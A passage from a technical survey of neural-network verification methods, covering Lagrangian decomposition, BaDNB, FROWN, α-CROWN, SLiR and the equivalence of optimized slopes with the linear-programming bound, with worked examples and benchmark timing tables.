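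In the example, $\rho$ starts at $(-1,1)$, where the bound is $-1$, and $\eta=1$ for both neurons. As before, $x=-1$ and $z_B=(0,0)$. The first pass moves $x$ to $-0.8$ and $z_B$ to $(0,0.2)$, and the second moves them to $-0.76$ and $(0,0.24)$. This gives $z_A=(-0.52,0.24)$, so the update produces $\rho=(-0.48,1)$ and a bound of $-0.56$, which proves $f(x)>-0.6$. A supergradient step of the same nominal size lowered the bound from $-1$ to $-2$. Solving the inner problem exactly would raise the bound to $-1/2$ in a single update.

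### Starting points and batches

Like the earlier dual, the decomposition can start from the result of a backward pass, by setting $\rho$ to the vector $\nu$. In the example, CROWN's slope of 1 corresponds to $\rho=(-1,1)$, which supergradient ascent reached from zero in one step.

In branch and bound, each subproblem starts from its parent's $\rho$. If the child's pre-activation bounds are no looser than the parent's, its initial bound is no looser either, because a split constraint shrinks the range of one neuron's $z_B$ and a minimum over a smaller set cannot be lower.

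The solvers are fast mainly because their iterations consist of forward and backward passes, as in the earlier dual, so existing deep-learning software can run them on a GPU and use the structure of convolutions. They can also solve many problems in one batch. When a verifier bounds a layer's neurons, it can compute the lower and upper bounds for all of them at once. In branch and bound, it can batch over subproblems as well, and some of De Palma and colleagues' experiments ran up to 45,000 bound computations together.

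### Bound quality against time

De Palma and colleagues first tested the bounds without branching, on CIFAR-10 images and a convolutional network with 6,244 ReLUs that they had trained on adversarial examples. Each image required nine bounds, one per wrong label, at a perturbation size of $12/255$. For reference, the commercial solver Gurobi solved the linear programs to optimality on four CPU cores. The other methods ran on one GPU. The iterative solvers all started from CROWN and ran for the same average time.

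CROWN's bounds were much tighter than those from Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes, for about the same computation. The iterative solvers took roughly a thousand times as long as CROWN, but a few iterations were enough to improve CROWN's loosest bounds. In the same amount of time, supergradient ascent gave consistently tighter bounds on the decomposition than on the earlier dual, and the proximal method's bounds were tighter still on average. The paper plots the gaps to the LP bound, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences.

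Another test evaluated the decomposition at the $\mu$ that the earlier solver had found. This usually tightened the bound, as the theorem predicts, but optimizing $\rho$ from the start worked better. On a network trained without a defence, the earlier dual sometimes gave loose bounds even after 1,040 iterations, and the decomposition had a larger advantage.

Setting a time limit on Gurobi worsened the bounds without noticeably shortening the run, because each iteration of its dual simplex algorithm takes so long.

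### The effect inside branch and bound

Tighter bounds are useful in branch and bound only if they save more time than they take to compute. To measure this, De Palma and colleagues kept the branch-and-bound verifier BaBSR and changed only the method that computes the final bound of each subproblem. The benchmark, called OVAL, has three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, trained with Wong and Kolter's method: Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (6,756). Each comes with 100 properties, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard for BaBSR. The time limit was one hour, and timeouts count as one hour in the averages. Gurobi ran on six CPU cores and the other methods on one GPU.

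| Bounding method | Base: mean time (timeouts) | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, exact linear program | 1,352 s (25%) | 1,237 s (17%) | 783 s (7%) |
| Better of CROWN and Wong–Kolter | 2,418 s (66%) | 3,043 s (84%) | 2,055 s (53%) |
| Earlier dual, supergradient | 813 s (20%) | 639 s (13%) | 257 s (4%) |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 776 s (19%) | 562 s (12%) | 229 s (3%) |
| Decomposition, proximal | 809 s (20%) | 499 s (10%) | 207 s (3%) |

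Replacing Gurobi with any of the GPU dual solvers sped up verification considerably, even though their bounds were looser. On Base, the proximal version handled about 166,000 subproblems per property in less time than the Gurobi version took to handle about 7,000. The choice of dual mattered less. Compared with the earlier dual, the proximal method saved about a fifth of the time on Wide and Deep and almost nothing on Base. The GPU's advantage also depends on how many cores the CPU baseline gets. In the 2020 experiments, which used other properties and ran Gurobi on a single core, the proximal version was about four times as fast as Gurobi on Base, compared with 1.7 times here.

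The propagation bounds did worst by far, and the running example suggests one reason. In the branch $z_1\ge 0$, backward propagation treats neuron 1 as linear, which fixes $\rho_1$ at $-1$ and leaves the bound at $-1$. In the decomposition, $\rho_1$ is still free and neuron 1 contributes $3\min(0,1+\rho_1)$, so the bound rises to $-1/2$ at $\rho_1=-1/2$. β-CROWN later gave propagation methods a separate multiplier for the split constraint.

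### BaDNB

De Palma and colleagues combined the proximal solver with three other changes in a complete verifier called BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound):

- **Choosing the neuron to split.** BaBSR scores every unstable neuron with a rough estimate of how much a split would raise the bound, and splits the neuron with the highest score. BaDNB uses a modified score that favours splits which help both branches. It takes up to two candidates per layer, bounds both branches of each candidate with fast propagation, and picks the candidate whose weaker branch has the highest bound. With the proximal solver held fixed, this cut the mean time on Deep from 234 to 32 seconds, and on Base from 823 to 546.
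- **Pre-activation bounds.** BaDNB computes these only once, before any split, using the better of CROWN's and Wong and Kolter's bounds for each layer. On Base, this increased the average number of subproblems from about 57,000 to 97,000 compared with updating the bounds after every split, but the mean time still fell from 385 to 329 seconds.
- **Number of iterations.** The verifier increases the number of solver iterations when it expects tighter bounds to gain more per second than further splits would. On Wide, the mean time fell from 230 to 166 seconds.

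BaDNB also evaluates the network at the input that the solver finds for each subproblem. If the property fails at that input, the search ends with a counterexample.

The final comparison added two larger networks, one with 16,643 ReLUs tested at $\varepsilon=2/255$ and one with 49,411 tested at $\varepsilon=8/255$. The baselines were BaBSR with Gurobi, Gurobi's mixed-integer solver on the exact problem, and three verifiers from a 2020 competition: ERAN, nnenum and VeriNet.

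| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 309 s (7%) | 166 s (4%) | 10.5 s (0%) | 211 s (5%) | 667 s (14%) |
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352 s (25%) | 1,237 s (17%) | 783 s (7%) | 1,314 s (26%) | 1,461 s (36%) |
| Mixed-integer solver | 2,582 s (57%) | 1,703 s (38%) | 1,831 s (25%) | 1,353 s (26%) | 1,611 s (38%) |
| ERAN | 806 s (5%) | 632 s (9%) | 546 s (0%) | 1,137 s (28%) | 1,542 s (41%) |
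| nnenum | – | – | – | 1,081 s (29%) | 1,431 s (39%) |
| VeriNet | – | – | – | 846 s (23%) | 1,225 s (34%) |

De Palma and colleagues report that BaDNB cut average verification times by factors of up to 50. It was 52 times as fast as ERAN on Deep but only 2.6 times as fast on Base, where ERAN timed out on slightly fewer properties. On the two larger networks, BaDNB was 4.0 and 1.8 times as fast as VeriNet, the best of the competition verifiers. But those verifiers ran on CPUs, and on the larger networks they stopped after five minutes, although the averages count each of their timeouts as a full hour. They might have solved more properties in an hour, so the comparison probably overstates BaDNB's lead.

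### Descending in the primal problem

A verifier can also approach the LP bound from above. Bunel, Hinder and colleagues (2020), in *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems*, rewrite the relaxation so that plain gradient descent can solve it. For each neuron, the relaxation requires $\underline h(z)\le y\le\overline h(z)$, and a solver that moves $y$ and $z$ freely can violate this. They instead give each neuron a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1 and set

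$$y=(1-\theta)\,\underline h(z)+\theta\,\overline h(z).$$

The only free variables are now the input and the $\theta$ values. A forward pass computes all the others, and the result always satisfies the relaxed constraints. Backpropagation gives the gradient, and after each step the solver clips the input and the $\theta$ values back into their ranges.

In the example, $\underline h$ is ReLU and $\overline h$ is the top edge of the triangle. At the starting point $x=0$, with $\theta=0$ for neuron 1, the objective is 0 and its derivative is 1 with respect to $x$ and $1/2$ with respect to $\theta$. A step of size $1/2$ moves $x$ to $-1/2$, clipping keeps $\theta$ at 0, and the objective reaches its optimum of $-1/2$.

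The derivatives from backpropagation can serve as multipliers for the original convex problem, which gives a valid lower bound at every step, whereas the objective value is not a safe bound. In the example, the lower bound at $x=0$ is $-1$, the same as CROWN's, because the linear approximation of ReLU at $z_1=1$ has slope 1. At $x=-1/2$ the ReLU has a kink, and the lower bound depends on which slope the solver uses there. Slope 1 gives $-1$, slope 0 gives $-2$, and only slope $1/2$ gives $-1/2$, so the solver can be at the optimum without proving it. The convergence theory excludes this case by assuming functions with continuous gradients. For functions without them, Bunel and colleagues suggest smooth approximations or a different optimizer, but leave both to future work.

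The products of $\theta$ with other variables make the new problem non-convex, but its global minimum is still the optimum of the relaxation. Gradient descent can get stuck only where a neuron's upper and lower limits coincide, which for a triangle means the corners at $z=l$ and $z=u$. There $\theta$ has no effect on $y$ but does affect the gradient, so a bad value can keep the gradient from showing a direction of descent. A modified algorithm chooses a value of $\theta$ that lets the descent continue. Bunel and colleagues report that their method reaches small gaps between the upper and lower values after a few gradient steps, and that it solves large verification problems faster than both general and specialized solvers.

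One reason for the speed is that every gradient step carries information through the whole network. Bunel and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of maximizing the last variable in a chain where each variable may be no larger than the one before. Starting from zero, a general first-order method such as PDHG (primal-dual hybrid gradient) needs at least $n-1$ iterations on a chain of length $n$ before the first variable moves. Their method needs only one step if the step is large enough. Supergradient ascent on the decomposition has a similar weakness, because each group's solution depends only on the multipliers directly before and after it, though starting from a full backward pass helps. PDLP, a general linear-programming solver with GPU versions, builds on PDHG, so it has the same limit on deep networks unless its preprocessing shortens the chain.

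## 2019–2021: gradient ascent on the slopes, from FROWN to α-CROWN

The solvers of 2020 adjust the variables of a dual problem or of the relaxed network. A verifier can also keep backward linear bound propagation and adjust the lines that bound each activation. In the running example, the verifier maximizes $\alpha-1-|2\alpha-1|$ over the lower slope $\alpha$ instead of using the area rule's choice of $\alpha=1$.

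### Fastened CROWN

Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019), in *Fastened CROWN*, first worked out when a linear programming solver can improve on CROWN. If every activation has exactly one line below it and one above it, and the verifier uses the same lines whichever neuron it is bounding, then backward propagation already gives the exact optimum of the corresponding linear program. Improving on CROWN therefore requires dropping one of these conditions. The triangle relaxation drops the first by using two lines below each unstable ReLU. Their method, FROWN, drops the second by letting each target neuron choose its own lines.

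In the running example, giving each output its own slope tightens the bounds. Suppose the network had a second output equal to $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1)$. Its lower bound is the minimum of $\alpha(2x+1)$ on $[-1,1]$, which is $-\alpha$, so the best slope is 0 and gives the exact minimum of 0. The best slope for the original output is $1/2$. If both outputs share a slope, $\alpha=1/2$ loosens the second bound to $-1/2$, and $\alpha=0$ loosens the first to $-2$.

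FROWN uses projected gradient steps to maximize each neuron's lower bound and minimize its upper bound. After each gradient step, the optimizer moves any parameter outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. With more than two layers, the problem is generally not concave, so the steps may miss the best bounding lines.

The search only has to optimize each line's slope. For fixed slopes, raising the intercept of a lower line or lowering that of an upper line never loosens the bound, so each line should touch the graph, which determines its intercept.

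Changing the slopes is less predictable. Lyu and colleagues observed that a line closer to the activation everywhere between $l$ and $u$ can still give a looser final bound. The backward pass does not enforce $l\le z\le u$, so if it uses different lines from those that produced $l$ and $u$, the neuron's relaxed input can fall outside the interval, where the closer line may be worse. The optimizer therefore has to select lines by the final bound rather than by their distance from the activation.

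The experiments measured the largest $\varepsilon$ that each method could certify, on MNIST and on a data set for diagnosing faults in electric drives. The linear program had two lower lines for ReLU and up to three lines on each side for sigmoid. Both methods ran on one CPU.

| Network | CROWN | FROWN | Linear program | Time per image, FROWN | Time per image, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
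| Drives, 12 layers of 20, ReLU | 0.1996 | 0.2496 | 0.2740 | 4.4 s | 9.5 s |
| Drives, 12 layers of 20, sigmoid | 0.0782 | 0.1510 | 0.1081 | 8.7 s | 153 s |
| MNIST, 20 layers of 20, ReLU | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 | 43 s | 199 s |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100, ReLU | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 | 10 s | 446 s |
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100, sigmoid | 0.0156 | 0.0186 | 0.0177 | 13 s | 1,319 s |
| MNIST, 7 layers of 100, ReLU | 0.0241 | 0.0258 | no result | 45 s | over 10,000 s |

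On the 20-layer ReLU network, FROWN achieved about 90% of the linear program's improvement over CROWN. On the sigmoid networks in the table, it certified more than the linear program, probably because FROWN could adjust its bounding lines while the linear program's were fixed.

The linear program was unusable on CIFAR-10 networks with 2,048 neurons per layer, and even FROWN had to optimize neurons in groups, which saves time but loses some tightness. FROWN improved on CROWN by 18% to 38% for sigmoid networks of four to eight layers, but by only 1% to 9% for ReLU networks.

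### The α-CROWN algorithm

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, ran slope optimization on a GPU and used it inside branch and bound. The method is now called α-CROWN. For a ReLU network the only free parameters are the lower slopes, and the verifier looks for

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le 1}\;\min_{x\in X}\;\big(A(\alpha)\,x+d'(\alpha)\big),$$

where $A(\alpha)x+d'(\alpha)$ is the linear bound that one backward pass produces. (The paper prints a minimum over $\alpha$, but a maximum must be meant.) The inner minimum has a closed form, so only the slopes need an optimizer:

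1. Run CROWN with its fixed rule and use its slopes as starting values.
2. Run the backward pass with the current slopes to get a bound $b$.
3. If $b$ is the best bound so far, store it.
4. Differentiate $b$ with respect to every slope by backpropagating through the pass.
5. Move each slope along its derivative, then clip it to $[0,1]$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the bound proves the property or the steps run out, and return the stored bound.

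Xu and colleagues describe step 5 as projected gradient descent. An implementation can instead use Adam, as the supergradient solver for Lagrangian decomposition did, without affecting soundness.

The derivative in step 4 has a simple meaning while the pre-activation bounds stay fixed. Let $x^*$ be the input that minimizes the final linear function. Starting from $x^*$, go forward through the network and replace each activation by the line that the backward pass chose for it. This gives every neuron a relaxed input $z_i^*$. If $a_i$ is the coefficient that reached neuron $i$ in the backward pass, then

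$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial \alpha_i}=\begin{cases}a_i\,z_i^* & a_i>0\\ 0 & a_i<0.\end{cases}$$

A neuron with a negative coefficient uses its upper line, so its lower slope has no effect. For the others, the optimizer raises the slope if the relaxed input is positive and reduces it if the input is negative.

In the running example, neuron 1 has coefficient 1 and the derivative is $z_1^*=2x^*+1$. With a step size of 0.25, the run goes as follows.

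| Step | Slope $\alpha$ | Bound | Minimizer $x^*$ | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| 1 | 0.75 | $-0.75$ | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| 2 | 0.5 | $-0.5$ | any $x$ in $[-1,1]$ | from $-1$ to $3$ |

The third bound proves $f(x)>-0.6$. If the optimizer continues, the result depends on how it breaks the tie. Choosing $x^*=1$ gives the supergradient 3, which moves the slope to 1.25. Clipping returns the slope to 1 and the bound falls back to $-1$, which is why step 3 stores the best bound.

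The step size 0.25 happens to land exactly on the optimum. With 0.3, the slopes are 1, 0.7 and 0.4 and the bounds are $-1$, $-0.7$ and $-0.8$. The next step returns the slope to 1, and the cycle repeats without proving the property. Shrinking the step size during the run lets the slope settle near $1/2$.

### What a step takes in time and memory

Backpropagation computes the derivatives of the bound with respect to all slopes at once, in a small multiple of the time needed to compute the bound itself. Each step of gradient ascent therefore takes about as long as one bound computation plus one backpropagation pass, however many slopes there are.

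The length of the pass depends on which bounds the verifier recomputes. In *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, Le, Duong and colleagues (2026) describe the algorithm with pre-activation bounds recomputed in every step. The verifier substitutes back to the input from each layer, so a network with $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ layer substitutions per step. It would need only $L$ if the verifier kept the pre-activation bounds fixed and optimized only the output bound. Computing the gradient also takes more memory than plain CROWN, because backpropagation needs intermediate results that CROWN can discard.

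A verifier that recomputes pre-activation bounds can also optimize the slopes used to compute them. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) describe an implementation that stores separate slopes for each layer at which a backward pass starts, and separate sets for lower and upper bounds. One gradient step updates them all, and the objective contains only the output bounds. The gradient reaches the slopes of the earlier passes through $l$ and $u$, because the output bound depends on the triangles, which depend on $l$ and $u$. FROWN, in contrast, tightens each neuron's bounds as a goal in itself. LeCates and Wu decided against adding such a goal to the objective, because it can conflict with the output bound and the right balance between the two would differ between networks.

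The number of slopes grows quickly if every target neuron has its own set. In a network with four hidden layers of 100 unstable neurons each and a single output, the lower bound on one neuron takes 100 slopes in the second layer, 200 in the third and 300 in the fourth. That makes 60,000 slopes for the lower bounds and as many for the upper bounds. The lower bound on the output takes another 400. If all the neurons in a layer share one set for their lower bounds and one for their upper bounds, the total falls from 120,400 to 1,600. Sharing also reduces the number of derivatives and of the running averages that Adam keeps for each slope. These savings matter most in branch and bound, where a verifier may store slopes for thousands of open subproblems. Sharing doesn't shrink the coefficient matrices of the backward pass, which still have one row per target neuron, and it can loosen the bounds,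 as with the two outputs above.

Because the objective ignores the pre-activation bounds, a gradient step can loosen them, which may make more neurons unstable. LeCates and Wu's program Luna always uses the tightest pre-activation bounds found so far, but computes the derivatives as if it had used the new ones. Otherwise, a slope whose new bound was worse would get a derivative of zero and could not recover. They compared Luna with auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, on 11 benchmark sets from the 2025 verification competition, VNN-COMP, using 20 steps and the same initial step size for both programs. On CPUs, Luna's average bounds were tighter on five sets, equal on four and slightly looser on two. The largest difference was on a set of controller networks, where the average width between lower and upper bound was 43.4 for Luna and 48.5 for auto_LiRPA. On a GPU, Luna was roughly two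 to three times as fast.

### Bounds compared with linear programming

Xu and colleagues plotted the bound on one problem over 200 steps. With the initial slopes from the fixed rule, the bound was much looser than the linear program's optimum. After a few steps it was tighter than that optimum, because the optimization had also tightened the pre-activation bounds, which are fixed in the linear program. A new linear program with the improved pre-activation bounds again gave a slightly tighter bound than the optimized slopes. They report that optimizing the slopes takes one to two orders of magnitude less time than solving a linear program.

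### A complete verifier and its linear-program check

The complete verifier takes 100 gradient steps on the original problem. It then repeatedly picks a batch of 200 or 400 open subproblems, splits each on an unstable neuron chosen with BaBSR's score, and takes up to 10 steps on all the new subproblems in parallel. In each subproblem, the verifier sets $l=0$ or $u=0$ for the split neuron, which makes its activation linear.

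This treatment of a split isn't enough for completeness. The proof in the paper uses $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ on $[-1,1]$, which is zero everywhere, and the property $f(x)\ge 0$. Splitting both neurons gives four cases. The bound is 0 in the two cases where the neurons are both on or both off. In the other two, one neuron is on and the other is off, which is possible only at $x=0$ because they have the same input. Bound propagation ignores these conditions, minimizes $x$ or $-x$ over the whole interval, and gets $-1$. No neurons are left to split and no slopes are left to optimize, so the verifier can't prove the property.

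A linear program includes the split constraints, so it can detect a case that no input satisfies. Xu and colleagues prove that the verifier is complete if linear programs remove all such cases once every neuron is stable. Their proof assumes that bound propagation finds the exact minimum in the remaining cases, which is false in the running example. After a split on neuron 1, every neuron is stable and both branches contain inputs, but propagation still gives $-1$ for $z_1\ge 0$, where the true minimum is $-1/2$.

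The algorithm itself avoids this problem, because its linear programs also compute new lower bounds under the split constraints. In the example they would give $-1/2$ in each branch. To save time, the verifier solves them only when propagation stops making progress. In the experiments, it solved them when 12,000 subproblems were open. If a linear program proves a subproblem or shows it to be empty, the verifier tries the parent next, since success there removes all its descendants.

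The experiments used the same Base, Wide and Deep networks as the tests of Lagrangian decomposition but tested different properties, so the times differ from those in the earlier tables. The Base properties are split into three groups by how long BaBSR took to prove them. The time limit was one hour, and every method had one CPU core and one GPU, though BaBSR could use only the CPU. The table gives mean times in seconds.

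| Verifier | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with linear programs | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Linear programs with a learned splitting rule | 207 | 638 | 1,255 | 1,642 | 1,846 |
| BaBSR with Lagrangian decomposition | 15.7 | 51.9 | 628 | 511 | 230 |
| Fixed slopes, in batches | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Optimized slopes, no batches | 94.1 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
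| Optimized slopes, in batches | 11.9 | 42.0 | 634 | 375 | 81.6 |

With fixed slopes, the batched verifier was slower than BaBSR with linear programs on every group, even on a GPU, because its bounds were too loose to discard many cases. On Deep, optimizing the slopes made the batched verifier 37 times faster, while batching made the optimized version 3.5 times faster. With optimized slopes, the verifier was significantly faster than BaBSR even on a single CPU core.

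The gain over Lagrangian decomposition was smaller and less consistent. The two took about the same time on the hard Base properties, but slope optimization was 2.8 times as fast on Deep, where it needed an average of 1,439 subproblems compared with 6,721.

### Activations other than ReLU

Smooth activations often leave both lines free, not only the lower one. Where a sigmoid $\sigma$ bends downwards, which it does for positive inputs, it lies below each of its tangents:

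$$\sigma(z)\le\sigma(d)+\sigma'(d)(z-d).$$

FROWN optimizes the tangent point $d$. If $l\ge 0$, a tangent at any $d$ between $l$ and $u$ is a valid upper line, and the lower line is the chord joining the graph's endpoints. If $u\le 0$, the lower line is a tangent and the upper line is the chord. If the interval contains zero, a tangent is valid only if it also stays on the correct side of the graph at the far end, so the permitted range of $d$ is shorter. If no such tangent exists, the verifier uses the chord.

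Le and colleagues extended α-CROWN to PReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a learned number $a$ instead of setting them to zero. This needs only a small change to the ReLU rule. When $a$ is between 0 and 1, the line $\alpha z$ lies below the graph for any $\alpha$ between $a$ and 1, instead of between 0 and 1. They needed this to verify a network that decodes images sent over a radio link, where replacing PReLU with ReLU would have reduced image quality by about two decibels.

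A verifier can handle more complicated functions with a computation graph, which breaks a function into elementary operations. Mish, for example, is $z\tanh(\ln(1+e^z))$, which contains an exponential, a logarithm, a tanh and a product. Li and colleagues explain how α,β-CROWN gives each operation its own linear bounds. This covers almost any function without new mathematics, but the bounds loosen at every operation and the network becomes deeper.

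### Lines from shifting

Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, avoid this breakdown with a method called SLiR. For an activation $h$ and any slope $m$, they shift the line $mz$ up until it lies above the graph. The required shift is

$$\beta(m)=\max_{l\le z\le u}\big(h(z)-mz\big),$$

and the lower line uses the minimum instead. Every slope thus gives a valid line, and the optimizer is free to change it.

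The maximum lies at $l$, at $u$, or where the derivative of $h$ equals $m$. For tanh, this happens at $z=\pm\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-m}$, so the verifier only compares a few values. If there is no such formula, SLiR encloses the activation between two piecewise linear functions before the optimization starts. Making this enclosure sound requires only a bound on how steep the activation can be. Each gradient step then checks the ends of the linear pieces, which takes much less time than searching for the maximum again.

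Not all valid slopes are useful. For the ReLU of neuron 1 with $l=-1$ and $u=3$, slopes between 0 and 1 need no shift and give the line $\alpha z$. Slope 1.5 needs a shift of $-1.5$, and on $[-1,3]$ the line $1.5z-1.5$ lies below the line $z$ except at $z=3$. SLiR therefore restricts the slopes to those that occur on the boundary of the graph's convex hull. It also writes each slope as $m_{\min}+(m_{\max}-m_{\min})\,\sigma(\theta)$ with $\theta$ unrestricted, so the optimization needs no clipping. Allowing a wider range of slopes reduced the number of verified images from 86 to 79 on the LiSHT network described below, and optimizing the slopes directly instead of through $\theta$ reduced it from 32 to 24 on a network with the LogLog activation.

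Kern and colleagues compared SLiR with α-CROWN's own relaxations on 100 images per network. They ran 20 gradient steps for the lower output bounds and 20 for the upper ones on four CPU cores. The table gives the number of certified images and the total run time before and after optimization. For sigmoid and tanh, SLiR used the exact formulas.

| Activation and data set | α-CROWN: images certified | α-CROWN: time | SLiR: images certified | SLiR: time |
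|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, MNIST | 27 → 33 | 16 s → 3,185 s | 29 → 33 | 205 s → 4,966 s |
| Tanh, MNIST | 10 → 20 | 19 s → 3,579 s | 16 → 21 | 201 s → 4,953 s |
| GELU, MNIST | 64 → 70 | 7 s → 3,488 s | 72 → 75 | 647 s → 5,794 s |
| Swish, MNIST | 34 → 47 | 10 s → 3,959 s | 76 → 76 | 567 s → 5,860 s |
| LiSHT, MNIST | 0 → 9 | 9 s → 3,625 s | 81 → 86 | 950 s → 6,940 s |
| Mish, MNIST | 0 → 6 | 45 s → 16,172 s | 63 → 66 | 857 s → 6,213 s |
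| GELU, CIFAR-10 | 11 → 14 | 14 s → 19,465 s | 20 → 21 | 466 s → 17,880 s |
| Swish, CIFAR-10 | 2 → 5 | 15 s → 16,339 s | 23 → 23 | 434 s → 18,372 s |
| Mish, CIFAR-10 | 0 → 1 | 451 s → 76,707 s | 19 → 20 | 462 s → 18,806 s |

For sigmoid and tanh, where α-CROWN has hand-made relaxations, optimization removed most of the difference between the two methods, and α-CROWN took about a third less time. SLiR stayed ahead on GELU, although α-CROWN has a hand-made relaxation for it too. In the seven rows from GELU on MNIST downwards, SLiR certified more images before optimization than α-CROWN did after it. The choice of lines mattered more than optimizing them, which added at most five images to SLiR's totals in those rows. Breaking a function into elementary operations was especially slow for Mish, where SLiR was both faster and tighter.

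Even so, on the CIFAR-10 network with GELU, an attack found no harmful input for 60 of the 100 images, and SLiR certified only 21 of those, leaving 39 undecided. A step described as "one pass plus its gradient" can also take much longer than one pass. On the MNIST network with GELU, α-CROWN's 40 steps took about 520 times as long as its initial pass, or roughly 13 initial passes per step. These runs were on a CPU, and the comparison between SLiR and α-CROWN could differ on a GPU, for which α-CROWN was designed.

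## 2019–2021: why optimized slopes can match the linear program and sometimes beat it

Slope optimization and the Lagrangian methods search the same dual problem. Every choice of slopes corresponds to one choice of multipliers, and for fixed pre-activation bounds the best slopes usually give the same bound as the linear program. α-CROWN can still produce a tighter bound than a linear programming solver because it also improves the pre-activation bounds, which the solver keeps fixed.

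### From slopes to multipliers

Suppose each activation lies between two lines,

$$\underline a z+\underline b\;\le\; h(z)\;\le\;\overline a z+\overline b\qquad\text{for } l\le z\le u .$$

As in the dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, $\mu_{i+1}$ is the multiplier of the linear layer $z_{i+1}=W_iy_i+b_i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the multiplier of the activation. Here the positive part $[\lambda_i]_+$ prices the upper line and the negative part $[\lambda_i]_-$, taken as a magnitude, prices the lower line. The terms for one activation are then

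$$[\lambda]_+\,(y-\overline a z-\overline b)+[\lambda]_-\,(\underline a z+\underline b-y).$$

Choose the multipliers so that every hidden variable has coefficient zero in the penalized objective. Working from the output to the input, this gives

$$\mu_k=-c,\qquad \lambda_i=W_i^T\mu_{i+1},\qquad \mu_i=\overline a_i[\lambda_i]_+-\underline a_i[\lambda_i]_- ,$$

where the slopes multiply entry by entry. Salman and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues both give this formula, apart from sign conventions. Only the input and the constants remain, and the dual function equals

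$$\min_{y_1\in X}\big(-(W_1^T\mu_2)^Ty_1\big)-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\mu_{i+1}^Tb_i+\sum_{i=2}^{k-1}\big([\lambda_i]_-^T\underline b_i-[\lambda_i]_+^T\overline b_i\big).$$

Backward linear bound propagation computes the same number, but its coefficients have the opposite signs to $\lambda$ and $\mu$. When the pass reaches a neuron, the coefficient of its output is $-\lambda$, and after a line replaces the activation, the coefficient of its input is $-\mu$. If $\lambda$ is negative, the output's coefficient is positive, so the pass uses the lower line. One backward pass therefore evaluates the dual function at one point, and CROWN's rule and Wong and Kolter's parallel lines correspond to different points.

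For ReLU, the lower line $\alpha z$ stands in for the two lower edges of the triangle, $y\ge 0$ and $y\ge z$. Let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the multipliers of these edges. Their penalties add up to

$$\pi_0(-y)+\pi_1(z-y)=(\pi_0+\pi_1)(\alpha z-y),\qquad \alpha=\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0+\pi_1}.$$

Giving each of the two edges its own Lagrange multiplier is thus equivalent to giving one multiplier to the single line $\alpha z$. The lower slope $\alpha$ is the edge $y\ge z$'s share of the two multipliers' total, which is how Wong and Kolter defined their $\alpha$.

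In the running example the coefficient of neuron 1 is $+1$, so $\lambda=-1$ and $\mu=-\alpha$. With these multipliers, the dual function of Dvijotham and colleagues equals the backward bound $\alpha-1-|2\alpha-1|$ for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The dual function is also defined for slopes outside this range. At $\alpha=1.5$ the activation's term, $\min\{-\mu,\,0,\,3(\mu-\lambda)\}$, is $-1.5$, the shift that makes a line of slope 1.5 a valid lower line in SLiR.

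### The best slopes attain the LP bound

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) states that optimal slopes reach the optimum of the linear program for fixed pre-activation bounds. Its proof converts the linear program's optimal multipliers into slopes using the ratio above. The proof relies on Wong and Kolter's complementarity argument, which can fail at the corners of the triangle. A layer-by-layer proof shows when it fails.

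Let $S$ be the set of outputs of the second-to-last hidden layer that the relaxed constraints allow. If there is only one hidden layer, $S$ is the input region. Assume that every point in $S$ gives the last hidden layer inputs $z$ between its bounds $l$ and $u$. The objective is $\sum_j a_jy_j$ plus a constant. For a given $z$, the linear program lowers $y_j$ to $\max(0,z_j)$ where $a_j\ge 0$ and raises it to the upper edge where $a_j<0$. For an unstable neuron with $a_j\ge 0$,

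$$a_j\max(0,z_j)=\max_{0\le\alpha_j\le 1}a_j\alpha_jz_j .$$

Let $B(y,\alpha)$ be the expression that one step of backward propagation produces, with $y$ the output of the earlier layer. The LP bound is then

$$\min_{y\in S}\;\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}B(y,\alpha)=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\;\min_{y\in S}B(y,\alpha).$$

The minimax theorem allows the exchange because $B$ is linear in each of $y$ and $\alpha$ when the other is fixed, and both range over bounded convex sets. For fixed $\alpha$, the inner problem on the right is the linear program of a network with one fewer hidden layer. Repeating the argument down to the input shows that the LP bound equals the maximum of the backward bound over all slopes.

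The assumption about $l$ and $u$ must hold at every layer. It does hold if the verifier computes the bounds by interval arithmetic or by backward propagation through the same triangles, since neither can give a narrower range than the relaxation allows. It can fail if the bounds come from a stronger method. For example, take two inputs in $[-1,1]$ and minimize $-\mathrm{ReLU}(w)$, where

$$w=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)-1 .$$

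The exact range of $w$ is $[-1,1]$. With these bounds the linear program gives $-1$, the true minimum. The coefficients in the backward pass are all negative, so it uses upper lines everywhere, has no slope to adjust, and gives $-1.5$. The linear program gets a tighter bound by adding the upper edge $2y\le w+1$ and the lower edge $y\ge w$, each with multiplier 1, to get $y\le 1$. No lower slope can reproduce that combination. With the range $[-1,2]$ from backward propagation, both methods give $-2$.

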